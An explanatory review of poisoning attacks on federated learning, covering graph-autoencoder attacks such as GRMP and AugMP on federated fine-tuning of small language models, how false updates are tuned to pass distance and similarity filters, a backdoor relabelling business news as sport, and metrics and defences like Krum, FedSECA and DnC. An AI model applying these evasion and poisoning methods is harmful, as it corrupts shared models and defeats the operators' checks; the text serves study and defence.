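In step 5, the attackers look for the update that maximises

error − λ(d − d_T) − (ρ/2)(d − d_T)² − two similar terms for cosine similarity

Here d is the false update's distance from the combined update, d_T is the limit on that distance, and λ and ρ set the size of the penalties. The squared term also penalises an update closer than the limit, so it pulls d towards d_T from both sides. GRMP's November version sets d_T to the average distance between the overheard honest updates and the previous round's combined update, so its attackers aim for the distance of a typical honest update.

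The penalty λ should rise when the false update is too far away, as it does in AugMP. The formulas for the graph-autoencoder attack, VGAE-MP and the November version of GRMP lower it instead, which may be a misprint.

The autoencoder's purpose also changed between versions. In July 2025, Cai and colleagues described training it to rebuild the graph badly, so that the new graph would differ from the honest one. In the November version and in AugMP, it is trained to rebuild the graph as accurately as possible. The rebuilt graph still differs from the original, partly because its entries must lie between 0 and 1, while cosine similarities can be negative. But the autoencoder is not trained to make this difference harm the model, and in AugMP the harm comes from step 5.

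### Clients or coordinates as nodes

These attacks use two kinds of graph. In the original attack and the July version of GRMP, each node is a client's update, and a link means that two clients sent similar updates. In VGAE-MP, AugMP, and the November version of GRMP, each node is a single parameter. The attackers describe each parameter by the values that the observed clients gave it, and a link means that two parameters changed in similar proportions across clients.

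| Attack | Nodes | Clients | Rounds | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph autoencoder, 2024 | Clients | 5 honest and 1 malicious in the basic test | 100 | Linear image classifiers |
| VGAE-MP, 2024 | Coordinates | 5–30 honest, 1–5 malicious | 100 | Linear image classifiers |
| GRMP, July 2025 | Clients | 4 honest, 2 malicious | 20 | DistilBERT |
| GRMP, November 2025 | Coordinates | 5 honest, 2 malicious | 50 | DistilBERT, Pythia |
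| AugMP, May 2026 | Coordinates | 5 honest, 2 malicious | 50 | DistilBERT, Pythia, Qwen2.5 |

The client graphs are very small. In the July experiment, each round's graph has four nodes, one for each honest client, and at most six links, although attackers can also keep updates from earlier rounds.

The coordinate graphs have the opposite problem. Clients in the November and AugMP experiments send LoRA updates, which are changes to small low-rank matrices added to a language model whose other weights are frozen. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a client can train two thin matrices whose product has the same shape, which at rank 8 takes 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Even so, a DistilBERT client in AugMP's basic setting trains 888,580 parameters, and a full table of their pairwise similarities would have almost 800 billion entries.

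Cai and colleagues therefore build AugMP's graph from only 500 or 1,000 parameters, roughly 0.05% to 0.1% of those the server receives in a basic LoRA update. They don't explain how the attackers set the remaining parameters before the final adjustment.

### What the spectral step preserves

The eigenvectors of each graph are perpendicular and have length 1, so the product B̂Bᵀ is an orthogonal matrix, which can only rotate or reflect vectors. If the nodes are coordinates, this matrix acts on each honest update separately, so the new updates have the same lengths as the honest ones and the same angles between them.

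However, the angles between the new updates and the original honest ones, which the server also receives, can change. In the running example, suppose the matrix rotates every update by a quarter turn. Honest client 1's update, (1.2, 2), becomes (−2, 1.2), and honest client 5's update, (1.2, −2), becomes (2, 1.2). Both still have length 2.33, and their cosine similarity is still −0.47. But (−2, 1.2) is 3.23 units from the honest mean, further than any honest client's update. Its cosine similarity to the mean is −0.86, and its first coordinate is almost 18 honest standard deviations below the mean, so a server would notice it immediately.

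How far the step rotates an update depends on how well the autoencoder rebuilds the graph:

- If it rebuilds the graph perfectly and the eigenvectors match, nothing changes. The attackers start from a copy of an honest update, as in the mimic attack.
- If the rebuilt eigenvectors are unrelated to the original ones, the result resembles random noise with the length of an honest update. Over 500 coordinates, its cosine similarity to any given honest update would typically be only about 0.04 in size.

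The sign of each eigenvector is arbitrary, so two nearly identical graphs can produce very different false updates if the software returns their eigenvectors with different signs.

If the nodes are clients, the orthogonal matrix mixes the updates of different clients. Each new vector is a weighted sum of the client vectors in the graph, with squared weights that add up to 1. (In the 2024 attack, clients send whole models instead of changes, but the arithmetic is the same.) Mixing doesn't preserve the lengths of individual vectors. For example, weights of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 on honest clients 1, 2 and 5 give (1, 2.67), which is longer than any honest update and lies 2.67 units from the mean.

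With a client graph, the spectral step therefore preserves neither the length of an update nor its angles to other updates. It does preserve the sum, across all the new vectors, of the products of any two coordinates, but an attacker sends only one of those vectors. With a coordinate graph, the step preserves relations between clients but changes relations between coordinates. In both cases, it changes the relations that the graph describes and preserves the others. Any other orthogonal matrix would preserve the same quantities, even one that the attackers drew at random without learning a graph.

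The step may still help attackers avoid sending identical vectors. If each AugMP attacker picks a different column of the new set, their vectors start out only as similar to each other as two honest updates are. But adding separate random noise to each attacker's vector would do the same without a neural network.

### What "higher-order correlation" can mean

Both GRMP papers attribute the attack's stealth to "higher-order correlations" among honest updates. In statistics, the term usually means relations that pairwise correlations miss, such as a pattern that appears only when three variables are considered together. But the graphs in these attacks store only pairwise similarities.

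For instance, they would miss the curve that links the two coordinates in the running example. Those coordinates have a cosine similarity of zero across the five honest clients, so the graph would show no link between them.

Unlike correlation, cosine similarity also doesn't subtract the mean, so two parameters that every honest client increases by about the same amount will have a similarity close to 1, even if the small differences between clients are unrelated.

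However large the graph is, it contains no more information than the honest updates the attackers observed. If they observe five updates to a model with 500 parameters, the similarities for all 124,750 pairs of parameters follow from 2,500 numbers, five for each parameter. The similarity matrix, with ones on its diagonal, has rank at most five, so every column is a weighted sum of the same five columns.

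With five observations, many parameters also look similar by chance. If the values are independent and normally distributed around zero, the cosine similarity of two unrelated parameters is above 0.8 or below −0.8 about 6% of the time. A graph of 500 unrelated parameters would contain about 7,000 such links. Li and colleagues note that VGAE-MP can work with a single overheard model, though less effectively. With one model, every similarity is 1 or −1, so the graph shows only which parameters have the same sign.

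In graph learning, "higher-order" can also refer to indirect relations. Each encoder layer in the autoencoder combines a node's information with that of its neighbours, so after two layers a node's vector also reflects its neighbours' neighbours. This is a reasonable use of the term, and a nonlinear network can also respond to nonlinear relations. But the network is trained mainly to reproduce the table of pairwise similarities, so nothing rewards it for capturing a relation missing from that table. Averaging over many links might reduce the noise in individual similarities, but it can't recover information that the observed updates don't contain.

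### The image experiments

Li and colleagues tested the original attack on support vector machines, classifiers that separate classes with straight boundaries. Without an attack, the clients' accuracy quickly reached 96%. Under attack, the shared model's accuracy fluctuated around 82% on handwritten digits, 81% on pictures of clothing and 25% on CIFAR-10.

The effect varied between clients. On the digits, one client's accuracy fell from 75% to 55% and another's from 92% to 59%. On the clothing pictures, two clients' accuracy fell by 37% and 24%, but two others' may have improved slightly. With two attackers, adding honest clients reduced the damage, as expected when the server averages the updates. Letting the attackers overhear 25 clients instead of 3 lowered average accuracy by a further 11% to 16%, depending on the dataset.

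This study also tested an ordinary variational autoencoder, which doesn't use a graph. Its false models were much further from the shared model than the honest ones were, while the graph autoencoder's were closer than the honest ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the graph makes the attack harder to detect. That may be right, but it isn't clear that the same distance limit applied to both autoencoders.

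Their convergence theorem says less about the attack's power than it may seem to. It puts an upper bound on the gap between the attacked model's error and the best possible error, which they say settles at

2 × D_a × L × d_T / (honest clients' data)

where D_a is the amount of data the attacker claims to have and L limits how quickly the error changes with the model. An upper bound limits how much harm the attack can do, but it doesn't show that the attack does any. The proof also assumes that the average of a squared quantity is no larger than the square of its average, which is true only if the quantity doesn't vary.

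### The language-model experiments

In the July 2025 test, Cai and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort news articles from the AG News dataset into four categories. Two of the six clients tried to make the model label business articles as sport if the articles contained financial words such as "stock" or "profit". The attack success rate, the share of these articles that the model labelled as sport, stayed below 2% at first and later rose to 60%. Overall accuracy was about 83%.

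Cai and colleagues interpret the slow start as deliberate, with the attackers behaving well until they have gained the server's trust. But the server's filter, as described, checks only how similar the updates are and keeps no record of a client's past behaviour, so waiting would gain the attackers nothing. A backdoor that builds up through many small shifts could produce the same curve. The graph also contains no information about words or categories, and Cai and colleagues don't explain which step of the attack directs the errors at business articles.

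They take 83% accuracy as evidence that the model still worked normally, but they don't report its accuracy without an attack. In the November experiment, an unattacked DistilBERT reached about 92% on the same dataset. That run had more rounds and more training per round, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an operator who expected around 90% would probably notice a drop to 83%.

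In the November version, Cai and colleagues dropped the targeted errors and aimed to lower accuracy in general. They compared GRMP with A Little Is Enough and with a random attack that draws false updates from a normal distribution fitted to the honest ones. DistilBERT's average accuracy was 89.5% under A Little Is Enough, 89.4% under the random attack and 81.7% under GRMP. Pythia, a somewhat larger model, averaged 89.4% without an attack, 86.8% under A Little Is Enough and 86.3% under the random attack. Under GRMP, its accuracy dropped sharply and then swung between 25%, the expected result of random guessing among four categories, and 70%.

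AugMP added the limit on similarity, a larger model and a second dataset, Yahoo! Answers, which has ten categories. The table shows roughly how many percentage points accuracy fell for the shared model and for the honest clients' own models.

| Model | Parameters | AG News, shared | AG News, clients | Yahoo, shared | Yahoo, clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 67 million | 10 | 12 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
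| Pythia | 160 million | 26 | 22 | 13 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 500 million | 5.8 | 9 | 11 | 5.1 |

Cai and colleagues also list the shared model's accuracy on Yahoo! Answers with and without the attack, which gives somewhat different drops of 7.6, 15.0 and 14.4 points. The largest model lost the least accuracy on AG News but not on Yahoo! Answers, so the results don't show that larger models are safer. All three models are small by current standards.

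Giving clients more parameters to train had no consistent effect either. On Yahoo! Answers, DistilBERT's accuracy under attack fell from 63.3% with the smallest LoRA matrices to 52.6% when clients trained all its parameters, while Qwen2.5's rose from 53.9% with the smallest matrices to 60.2% with the largest. The comparison includes accuracy without an attack only for the smallest matrices, so we can't tell how much of these changes comes from the attack and how much from the training method.

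Cai and colleagues also show two business articles that the attacked Qwen2.5 misclassified. The model labelled one, about petrol prices and Walmart's sales, as world news and fluently justified the label. But an unattacked model also misclassifies some articles, and language models can often produce plausible reasons for wrong answers, so two examples are weak evidence of what the attack changed.

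### Does the graph cause the damage?

To find out what each part of AugMP contributes, Cai and colleagues removed them one at a time in tests on AG News.

Without the squared penalty terms, the attack's effect was about 7% smaller on DistilBERT and 16% smaller on Pythia. The false updates were also easier to detect because their distances ranged from 1.0 to 2.8, while most honest distances were between 1.7 and 2.3. This supports the claim that the penalties keep false updates within the normal range.

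Removing the graph reduced the attack's effect by about 12% on DistilBERT and 20% on Pythia. It is unclear whether these are percentage points or relative reductions, so the graph could be essential to the attack or a minor improvement. The full attack lowered accuracy by about 10 points on DistilBERT and 26 on Pythia. If the figures are percentage points, the graph accounts for about 12 points on DistilBERT, more than the full attack's effect, and 20 on Pythia. If they are relative, it accounts for about 1.2 points on DistilBERT and 5 on Pythia.

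The version without the graph also changed the starting point by building false updates from the honest mean. These ended up about 60% closer to the combined update than honest ones, with a cosine similarity about 80% higher. Averages of several updates tend to look like this because much of the disagreement between clients cancels out. The experiment therefore shows that a vector with normal length and variation is a better starting point than the mean, but not that attackers need to learn a graph to get one. They could start from a single honest update, from the mean plus random noise, or from an honest update rotated by a random orthogonal matrix. The rotation would be the most informative control, since it preserves the same lengths and angles as the spectral step but uses nothing the autoencoder learned.

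### Stealth on an undefended server

In the November GRMP experiment and in AugMP, the server simply averaged the updates. Cai and colleagues judged stealth by plotting the distance and cosine similarity of honest and false updates, and the two groups largely overlapped. They didn't test whether Krum, the median or any other robust rule would have reduced the damage. The July experiment did include a filter with a changing threshold for cosine similarity, and the attackers stayed above the threshold throughout. That is evidence against one filter, but the experiment didn't include any other attack for comparison, so it's unclear how hard the filter was to evade.

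AugMP's plots are weaker evidence than they appear because they show quantities that the attack controls. Its penalties push the distance and similarity of each false update towards chosen values, so a close match mainly shows that the optimisation worked. A server could examine single coordinates, the direction of greatest variance or the duplication of updates over several rounds, none of which the attack controls.

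The distance measure also favours the attackers because their updates shift the average from which distances are measured. If two of seven clients send the same false update, the average moves two-sevenths of the way towards it, so the update's distance from the average is only five-sevenths of its distance from the honest mean. In the running example, two liars who send (1, −2) move the average to (1, −0.57). They are then 1.43 units from it, while the honest clients' distances range from 0.44 to 2.58. Honest client 1 is the farthest from the average, and the liars are in the middle of the range. Their false update therefore passes the distance test without a graph, an autoencoder or any optimisation.

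Researchers disagree about what counts as stealthy. In the 2024 experiments, false models were closer to the shared model than honest models were, and Li and colleagues considered them hard to detect. In the AugMP paper, false updates from A Little Is Enough are also unusually close, but Cai and colleagues consider this a sign of an attack. The later view is more convincing because a server can set a minimum distance as well as a maximum, but it implies that the attack by Li and colleagues would have been detectable too.

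The July filter rejects updates that are not similar enough to the others, while the filter defined in the AugMP paper rejects those that are too similar. A filter with only the second rule would accept an update that points directly away from all the honest ones, so the formal similarity limit requires little. This doesn't explain AugMP's success, because its plots suggest that its false updates are neither unusually similar nor unusually dissimilar to the others.

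Plain averaging also puts A Little Is Enough at a disadvantage, because that attack does more damage under robust rules. Beating it on an averaging server is therefore little evidence of which attack is stronger against a defended one. When the server only averages, one sufficiently large false update can do more damage than any of these attacks. Stealth matters only when the server has a defence, so a useful comparison would run each attack against the same robust rules and include Min-Max and a noisy version of A Little Is Enough.

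AugMP might well be effective against some of these rules. If its false updates are at normal distances from every honest one, Krum's distance scores won't favor the honest updates. Its effect against the coordinate-wise rules is harder to predict, because an update can have a normal total distance and still contain extreme values that a trimmed mean would remove.

### What the attackers need, and who has checked

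In all these attacks, the attackers must receive other clients' individual updates early enough to train an autoencoder and still send their own updates in the same round. Li and colleagues assume that attackers can intercept wireless transmissions. They argue that encryption prevents this only "to some extent" and cite known attacks on encrypted connections. A system that encrypts its traffic properly would not expose the updates in this way.

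AugMP's attackers also know the server's distance and similarity thresholds. Cai and colleagues argue that the attackers take part as legitimate clients, so they know the thresholds as every participant does. But a server can apply its thresholds without telling clients what they are, and it can change them after seeing each round's updates.

To deliberately increase the shared model's error, attackers also have to measure it, which normally requires labelled examples. The November GRMP paper says its attack needs no dataset, but doesn't explain how the attackers measure the error they are trying to maximise. AugMP's objective uses an independent test dataset. Such data is not hard to get for news articles, which are public, but could be for medical records.

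As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated the GRMP or AugMP results. The closest follow-up, *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), comes from an overlapping team. It proposes a defence and also tests established ones on the same two text datasets. With Qwen2.5 on AG News, accuracy averaged over 50 rounds was 85.7% with Multi-Krum, 88.0% with FoolsGold and 87.5% with FLTrust. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates keep pointing the same way, and FLTrust compares updates with one computed on the server's own clean data. But the attackers in this paper's threat model don't use a graph, and their updates are limited only in distance, not in similarity. The main comparison also leaves out an undefended server. The results therefore don't show how much of AugMP's damage these defences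 would prevent.

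## How is vulnerability measured?

Researchers measure vulnerability by how much an attack damages the model, how many attackers a defence catches, how closely false updates resemble honest ones, and how much room honest updates would leave for a future attack. The results often conflict because how normal an update looks doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it does.

### Damage to the model

The most direct measure is accuracy, the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly. For backdoors, researchers also report the attack success rate, the share of targeted inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Accuracy requires a labelled test set. The attack success rate also requires knowing which inputs the attacker targets, so researchers can compute it in a simulation, but an operator facing an unknown backdoor can't.

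Neither attack success rate nor accuracy means much alone. If attackers want every marked image labelled as a seven, and a tenth of the test images are sevens, a clean model that is unaffected by the mark will still have a success rate of about 10%. If they want marked news articles labelled as sport, a broken model that labels every article as sport will have a success rate of 100%, and only its low accuracy will distinguish it from a model with a subtle backdoor.

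Overall accuracy can also hide which classes an attack harms. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with a trimmed mean, then repeated the test after removing 90% of the examples of every class except one. The attack lowered overall accuracy from 71% to 43% with balanced classes and from 68% to 48% with unbalanced classes. The attack looks milder in the unbalanced test, but the average of the ten per-class accuracies there fell from 52% to 27%. The common class kept an accuracy of 64% and dominated the overall figure.

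A shared model's overall accuracy can hide worse results for individual clients. On FEMNIST, an attack reduced the shared model's accuracy from 82% to 66%, but accuracy was below 66% for most clients. Only two of the 50 defence papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed reported results per client.

The length of a test also matters. The A Little Is Enough attack, for example, damages training slowly, so a short experiment may end before the harm appears. *FedSECA* (Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, 2024) recommends looking at the whole course of training instead of only the final accuracy.

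The running example uses a simpler measure, the distance between the server's output and the honest mean. It requires no test data, but it requires knowing which clients are honest and is only a proxy for harm. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025), which studies servers that combine clients' predictions instead of their updates, shows that the combined prediction can be close to the honest average and still give the wrong class. For example, if there are two classes and honest clients give the correct one an average probability of 51%, lowering that probability by two percentage points changes the answer.

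### Catching the attackers

A defence that excludes clients has a true positive rate, the share of Byzantine clients it excludes, and a false positive rate, the share of honest clients it excludes by mistake. Calculating either rate requires knowing which clients are Byzantine, so these figures also come from simulations. The rates don't apply to the median or centred clipping, which exclude no clients. They also don't measure harm, since failing to exclude an attacker who sends the honest mean lowers the true positive rate but does no harm.

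A filter with good detection and false positive rates can still remove mostly honest clients. Suppose a server has 1,000 clients, 10 of them malicious, and its filter catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 5% of honest clients. It removes 9 attackers and about 50 honest clients, so about 85% of the clients it removes are honest. For at least half of the removed clients to be attackers, the false positive rate would have to be no higher than about 0.9%.

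With 200 attackers instead of 10, the same filter would remove 180 attackers and only 40 honest clients. Khan and colleagues describe 20% as a common benchmark for the share of malicious clients, and experiments at that level make false alarms look less important than they would be in a system with few attackers.

Removing 50 honest clients may still be worthwhile, since the malicious share of the remaining clients falls from 1% to about 0.1%. But errors can accumulate. If the server repeats the test every round, permanently removes flagged clients, and makes errors that are independent from round to round, it will have lost 64% of its honest clients after 20 rounds.

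In practice, the mistakes won't be independent, because a filter that looks for unusual updates will keep flagging clients with unusual data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* warns that there can be a long tail of users whose updates a server may mistake for noise. Suppose the 50 honest clients in the example all speak the same minority dialect and supply 5% of the test set. If the model's accuracy for them falls from 80% to 40% and doesn't change for anyone else, overall accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points. Losing 50 random clients instead would probably do almost no harm. Measuring the false positive rate separately for each group would reveal the problem, but a server that can't see its clients' data may not know which groups exist.

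Khan and colleagues also tested how detection errors affect FedRecover, a method that rebuilds a poisoned model after the server has removed the attackers. On FEMNIST, accuracy was 82% without an attack and 66% after one. When the server missed 30% of attackers and removed 30% of honest clients, the rebuilt model reached only 67%.

### Looking normal

Stealth measures compare false updates with honest ones. Researchers usually plot each update's distance from the server's output, or its cosine similarity to that output, and check whether the two groups overlap. They need to know which updates are false, but they don't need test data.

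In the running example, two attackers who send (1, −2) to an averaging server pass a distance test, with a distance of 1.43 from the aggregate. They also pass a similarity test, because their cosine similarity to the aggregate is 0.83, which falls within the honest clients' range of 0.02 to 0.95.

The plot can be reduced to one number, the probability that a randomly chosen attacker lies further out than a randomly chosen honest client. A value of 1 means distance separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. Here the value is 0.4, because the attackers lie further out than only two of the five honest clients.

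This overlap doesn't show how much harm the false updates do, because that depends on the aggregation rule. The same two updates cause an error of 0.57 under the plain mean and 2 under Krum. The overlap is also limited to the quantities plotted. For example, the attackers' updates are identical, while no two honest updates are closer than about 1, so a plot of distances between clients would make the attackers stand out.

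### Counting signs

Benjamin and colleagues argue that length and cosine similarity both miss important differences. A neural network's gradient typically has a few large entries and many small ones. The large entries dominate cosine similarity, so attackers can match those and corrupt the rest. Sign concordance gives every parameter the same weight:

sign concordance = (parameters with matching signs − parameters with opposite signs) / all parameters

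Suppose an honest gradient has one entry of 10 and 24 entries of 1, and an attacker flips the signs of the 24 smaller entries. The cosine similarity between the honest and altered gradients is still 0.61, but their sign concordance is −0.92.

From this, the server computes a concordance ratio for each client. It compares the client's update with every update, including itself, and scores each comparison +1 if the sign concordance is positive, −1 if negative and 0 if zero. The ratio is the average of these scores, or zero if the average is negative. FedSECA then holds a vote on the sign of each parameter, weighting clients by their ratios, and averages only the values that have the winning sign. It also shortens long updates and discards small entries.

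The table applies several measures to two lies from the running example. Multi-Krum keeps five of the seven clients.

| Measure | Both send (−10, 0) | Both send (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' distance from plain mean | 7.86 | 1.43 |
| Honest clients' distances from plain mean | 2.94 to 3.90 | 0.44 to 2.58 |
| Attackers' concordance ratio | 0 | 0.71 |
| Honest clients' concordance ratios | 0.14 to 0.43 | 0.43 to 1.00 |
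| Multi-Krum's true positive rate | 100% | 0% |
| Multi-Krum's false positive rate | 0% | 40% |
| Error of plain mean | 3.14 | 0.57 |
| Error of Krum | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The crude lie, (−10, 0), looks more dangerous if we consider only the plain mean's error, but the modest lie looks more dangerous under Krum. Sign concordance detects the crude lie but gives the modest one a higher score than honest clients 1 and 2. The attackers' signs agree with those of honest clients 3, 4 and 5 and with each other, so their votes break what would have been a tie on the second parameter and make its sign negative.

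Experiments show a similar limit. Benjamin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with five clients, two of them Byzantine, and scored it with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Against inner product manipulation, FedSECA scored 0.82 with the concordance ratio and 0.02 without it. Against A Little Is Enough, it scored 0.72 either way. They acknowledge that this attack evades the ratio and rely on discarding small entries to stop it. The ratio is therefore good evidence of a reversed direction, but it can't reliably show that an update is honest.

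### Measuring susceptibility before an attack

Measuring damage, detection and stealth requires observing an attack, but the honest updates contain some of the information needed to warn an operator beforehand.

One candidate is the ratio of gradient variance to gradient norm, which compares honest disagreement with honest progress:

variance-to-norm ratio = average squared honest spread / squared length of the honest mean

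In the running example, the ratio is 2.03/1 = 2.03. Suppose that attackers keep their updates at the root-mean-square honest distance from the honest mean and push directly against that mean. They can reverse a plain average only if the ratio exceeds (n/f)², which is 12.25 for two attackers among seven clients, so this attack cannot reverse the plain average here. But the honest mean shrinks as training converges, so the ratio will tend to rise, and a low value early in training is little evidence that later rounds are safe. The ratio also sums the variance over all directions, so it doesn't show in which directions an attacker could hide.

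The largest eigenvalue of the honest covariance matrix, λ_max, reflects how variance is spread across directions, and it determines the size of the unavoidable error. That error is about 0.76 in the running example but would be 0.54 if the same total variance were split equally between the two parameters. Estimating λ_max accurately takes many clients, and the estimate doesn't show whether moving the model in the direction of greatest variance would do any harm.

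Skewness matters because of attacks such as STRIKE, which hide in a dense group of honest updates to one side of the mean. A simple measure for one parameter is

skewness = (mean − median) / standard deviation

In the earlier example of nine honest clients, where six send 0 and three send 3, the skewness is 0.71. In the running example, it is 0.6 for the first parameter, but the standard deviation there is so small that the mean and median differ by only 0.1. The skewness is 0 for the second parameter, where the lie (1, −2) does its damage, so low skewness rules out only one of the ways to hide an attack.

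All of these quantities depend on the honest updates, but a server can't be sure which updates are honest. If the two Byzantine clients send the honest mean, (1, 0), during measurement, the server will calculate a variance-to-norm ratio of 1.45 instead of 2.03 and a λ_max of 1.43 instead of 2, which makes the system look safer than it is.

### Why tests underestimate vulnerability

A system's vulnerability depends on the strongest possible attack against it, which may not have been invented yet. A test with a fixed list of attacks finds only the worst one on the list, so its result is a lower bound on vulnerability. When Liu and colleagues added STRIKE to six older attacks, the worst accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell for all seven defences they tested, though often only slightly. Tests using only the older attacks had therefore overestimated these defences. For one of them, Aksel, the worst accuracy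 fell from 46.7% to 38.3%.

Adaptive tests raise this lower bound by designing the attack around the defence. In the running example, the attackers know that Krum, in its original form, scores an update by its distances to its nearest neighbours. If both send (−0.1, −2.35), each scores 4.6, just below the lowest honest score of 4.7, so Krum selects their update. The error rises from 2 to 2.59, and the first parameter moves backwards. This update is further from the honest mean than any honest client's, so it would stand out in a stealth plot, but Krum doesn't use that distance. An attack chosen to look normal therefore understated Krum's vulnerability.

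A proof instead bounds the worst-case error from above. For Krum with two Byzantine clients out of seven, the squared error of this attack is 3.3 times the average squared honest spread, while the proven bound on κ allows up to 9.7 times, so the true worst case lies somewhere between. Such gaps are common. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) notes that certified defences against poisoning rely on conservative bounds and are hard to generalise to other tasks and models.

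Khan and colleagues used FLDetector to show how much an adaptive test can change the assessment of a published defence. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its previous one and the change in the shared model, then removes clients whose updates keep differing from the predictions. In tests with slightly altered data, it made no errors on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, but it missed every attacker on FEMNIST.

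Khan and colleagues then had the attackers calculate the same predictions and add a harmful shift about as large as the average prediction error. The table shows the results when 20% of clients were malicious.

| Dataset | Single gradients: honest removed | Single gradients: attackers missed | Local training: honest removed | Local training: attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
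| Fashion-MNIST | 62% | 30% | 6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 33% | 17% | 67% |
| FEMNIST | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

On MNIST with single gradients, the detector removed almost half of the honest clients and none of the attackers. This raised attackers' share of the remaining clients from 20% to 31%. Khan and colleagues tried 32 settings, and the detector caught every attacker in only two of them. Both were on CIFAR-10 with fewer attackers, and the detector also removed 21% and 37% of the honest clients in those settings.

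Attackers can adapt to a whole class of defences in a similar way. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* builds each rule's conditions for accepting an update into the attacker's optimisation, and reports that these attacks consistently do more damage than its baselines. But adaptive tests also give only a lower bound on vulnerability, because an attack may fail either because the defence is strong or because the attackers searched badly.

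### Habits that distort results

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defence papers for common problems. About 30% used MNIST as their only dataset, half gave all clients similar data, and about 40% relied on simple attacks such as flipped labels or random noise. Only 24% tested large populations of devices, where most clients sit out any given round.

Measured vulnerability can depend heavily on the dataset. With 20% of clients malicious and a trimmed mean used for aggregation, accuracy barely fell on MNIST but fell by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. A defence tested only on MNIST may therefore seem effective because attacks do little damage on that dataset. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) still evaluates its defence on MNIST and two other sets of small greyscale images.

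Measured vulnerability even depends on how the data is divided among clients. Khan and colleagues split the same clothing images unevenly in two common ways. One method puts clients into groups and gives the members of each group similar data. The other uses the Dirichlet distribution to give every client a different mix of data. Without an attack, the most uneven versions of the two splits gave similar accuracies of 84% and 86%. Under the same attack, accuracy was 75% with groups and 59% without them, probably because the honest updates were more scattered without groups, giving the attackers more room to distort the aggregate.

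Some evaluation practices exaggerate vulnerability instead. On MNIST, an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% when clients sent single gradients for 2,000 rounds. When clients trained locally for longer, the model needed only 50 rounds, and accuracy fell from 98% to 96%. Khan and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the attackers having less time. About 40% of the papers used the slower, single-gradient method.

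Comparisons between papers are even less reliable, as Raj P V and colleagues also point out. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, found that papers differ in how unevenly they divide the data, how many attackers they include and whether those attackers share a dataset. Even plain averaging differs, with only some papers weighting it by the size of each client's dataset. *BackFed* also found errors in the code behind some results.

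A shared benchmark removes many of these differences. *SoK* ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training methods and two levels of heterogeneity, for a total of 2,040 combinations. On MNIST, the attacks that most damaged accuracy included A Little Is Enough, inner product manipulation and Min-Sum. On CIFAR-10, they included two simple attacks, random noise and flipped signs. Some defences still fail against simple attacks, so a thorough test should include them as well as adaptive attacks, even though withstanding them is poor evidence that a defence is strong.

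Consistent settings may still be unrealistic. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) found that conclusions from earlier robustness research don't carry over directly to production systems.

### Measures for language models

In July 2025, Cai and colleagues called for vulnerability measures designed for federated language models but didn't define one. Later papers from the same group, including the AugMP paper of May 2026, rely mainly on accuracy, distance and cosine similarity. It is unclear whether anyone else has since defined and validated such a measure.

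The two small matrices in a LoRA update affect the model only through their product, and different pairs can have the same product. In the simplest case, with one number in each matrix, the pairs (2, 3) and (4, 1.5) both give 6. They would change the model in the same way, but they are 2.5 apart, so a distance filter could accept one and flag the other. Comparing the products would solve this problem, but for large matrices it means comparing far more numbers.

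An outcome measure such as accuracy at sorting news articles into four categories doesn't show whether a model has started to give false or harmful answers in free text.

To validate a new measure, researchers would have to calculate it for many systems, then run strong adaptive attacks on them and check whether the systems with worse scores suffered more damage. They would also need to test the measure on models and datasets they hadn't used to design it. Cai and colleagues' July experiment used one model, one dataset and six clients, so it could contribute only one data point to this comparison.

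## Can the server use correlations to find colluding clients?

Colluding clients have to push the model in a common direction, which adds variance along that direction and may make their updates resemble one another more than honest clients' updates do. A server can use spectral filters to look for the extra variance, or client graphs to compare every pair of updates. Both methods can stop attacks that defeat older aggregation rules, but both depend on assumptions about how honest clients differ.

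### Extremes along one direction

The spectral filter by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, DnC (short for Divide-and-Conquer), works as follows:

1. The server reduces the number of dimensions, because the calculation isn't feasible on full updates of a large model.
2. It finds v, the direction of greatest variance among all the updates it received.
3. It projects each update onto v and gives it a score.
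4. It removes a fixed share of the updates, those with the highest scores, and averages the rest.

If the server measures from the mean of all updates, the score is

score of xᵢ = ((xᵢ − mean) · v)²

The reasoning is that a false update does much harm only if it deviates a lot in some direction. When 20% of clients shift their updates the same way by ten honest standard deviations, the variance in that direction is about 17 times the honest variance, so v should point along the shift.

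DnC's guarantee requires honest updates to be independent and identically distributed. In tests under that condition, DnC reduced the worst loss of accuracy from 32.5 to 6.3 percentage points on a larger CIFAR-10 network, from 11.6 to 1.8 on shopping records and from 4.4 to 1.9 on handwritten digits. In each case, the most damaging attack on DnC was one Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed against it, so these figures are more credible than results from older attacks alone.

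In the running example, the two attackers each send (1, −2), and the mean of all seven updates is (1, −0.57). The variance is 0.02 along the first axis and 2.24 along the second, so v is the second axis.

| Client | Position on second axis | Distance from mean along v | Removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | 2 | 2.57 | Yes |
| Honest 2 | 1 | 1.57 | Yes |
| Both attackers | −2 | 1.43 | No |
| Honest 5 | −2 | 1.43 | No |
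| Honest 3 | 0 | 0.57 | No |
| Honest 4 | −1 | 0.43 | No |

A filter that removes two updates drops honest clients 1 and 2 and keeps both attackers. The remaining updates average (0.98, −1.4), so the filter makes the same mistake as Multi-Krum.

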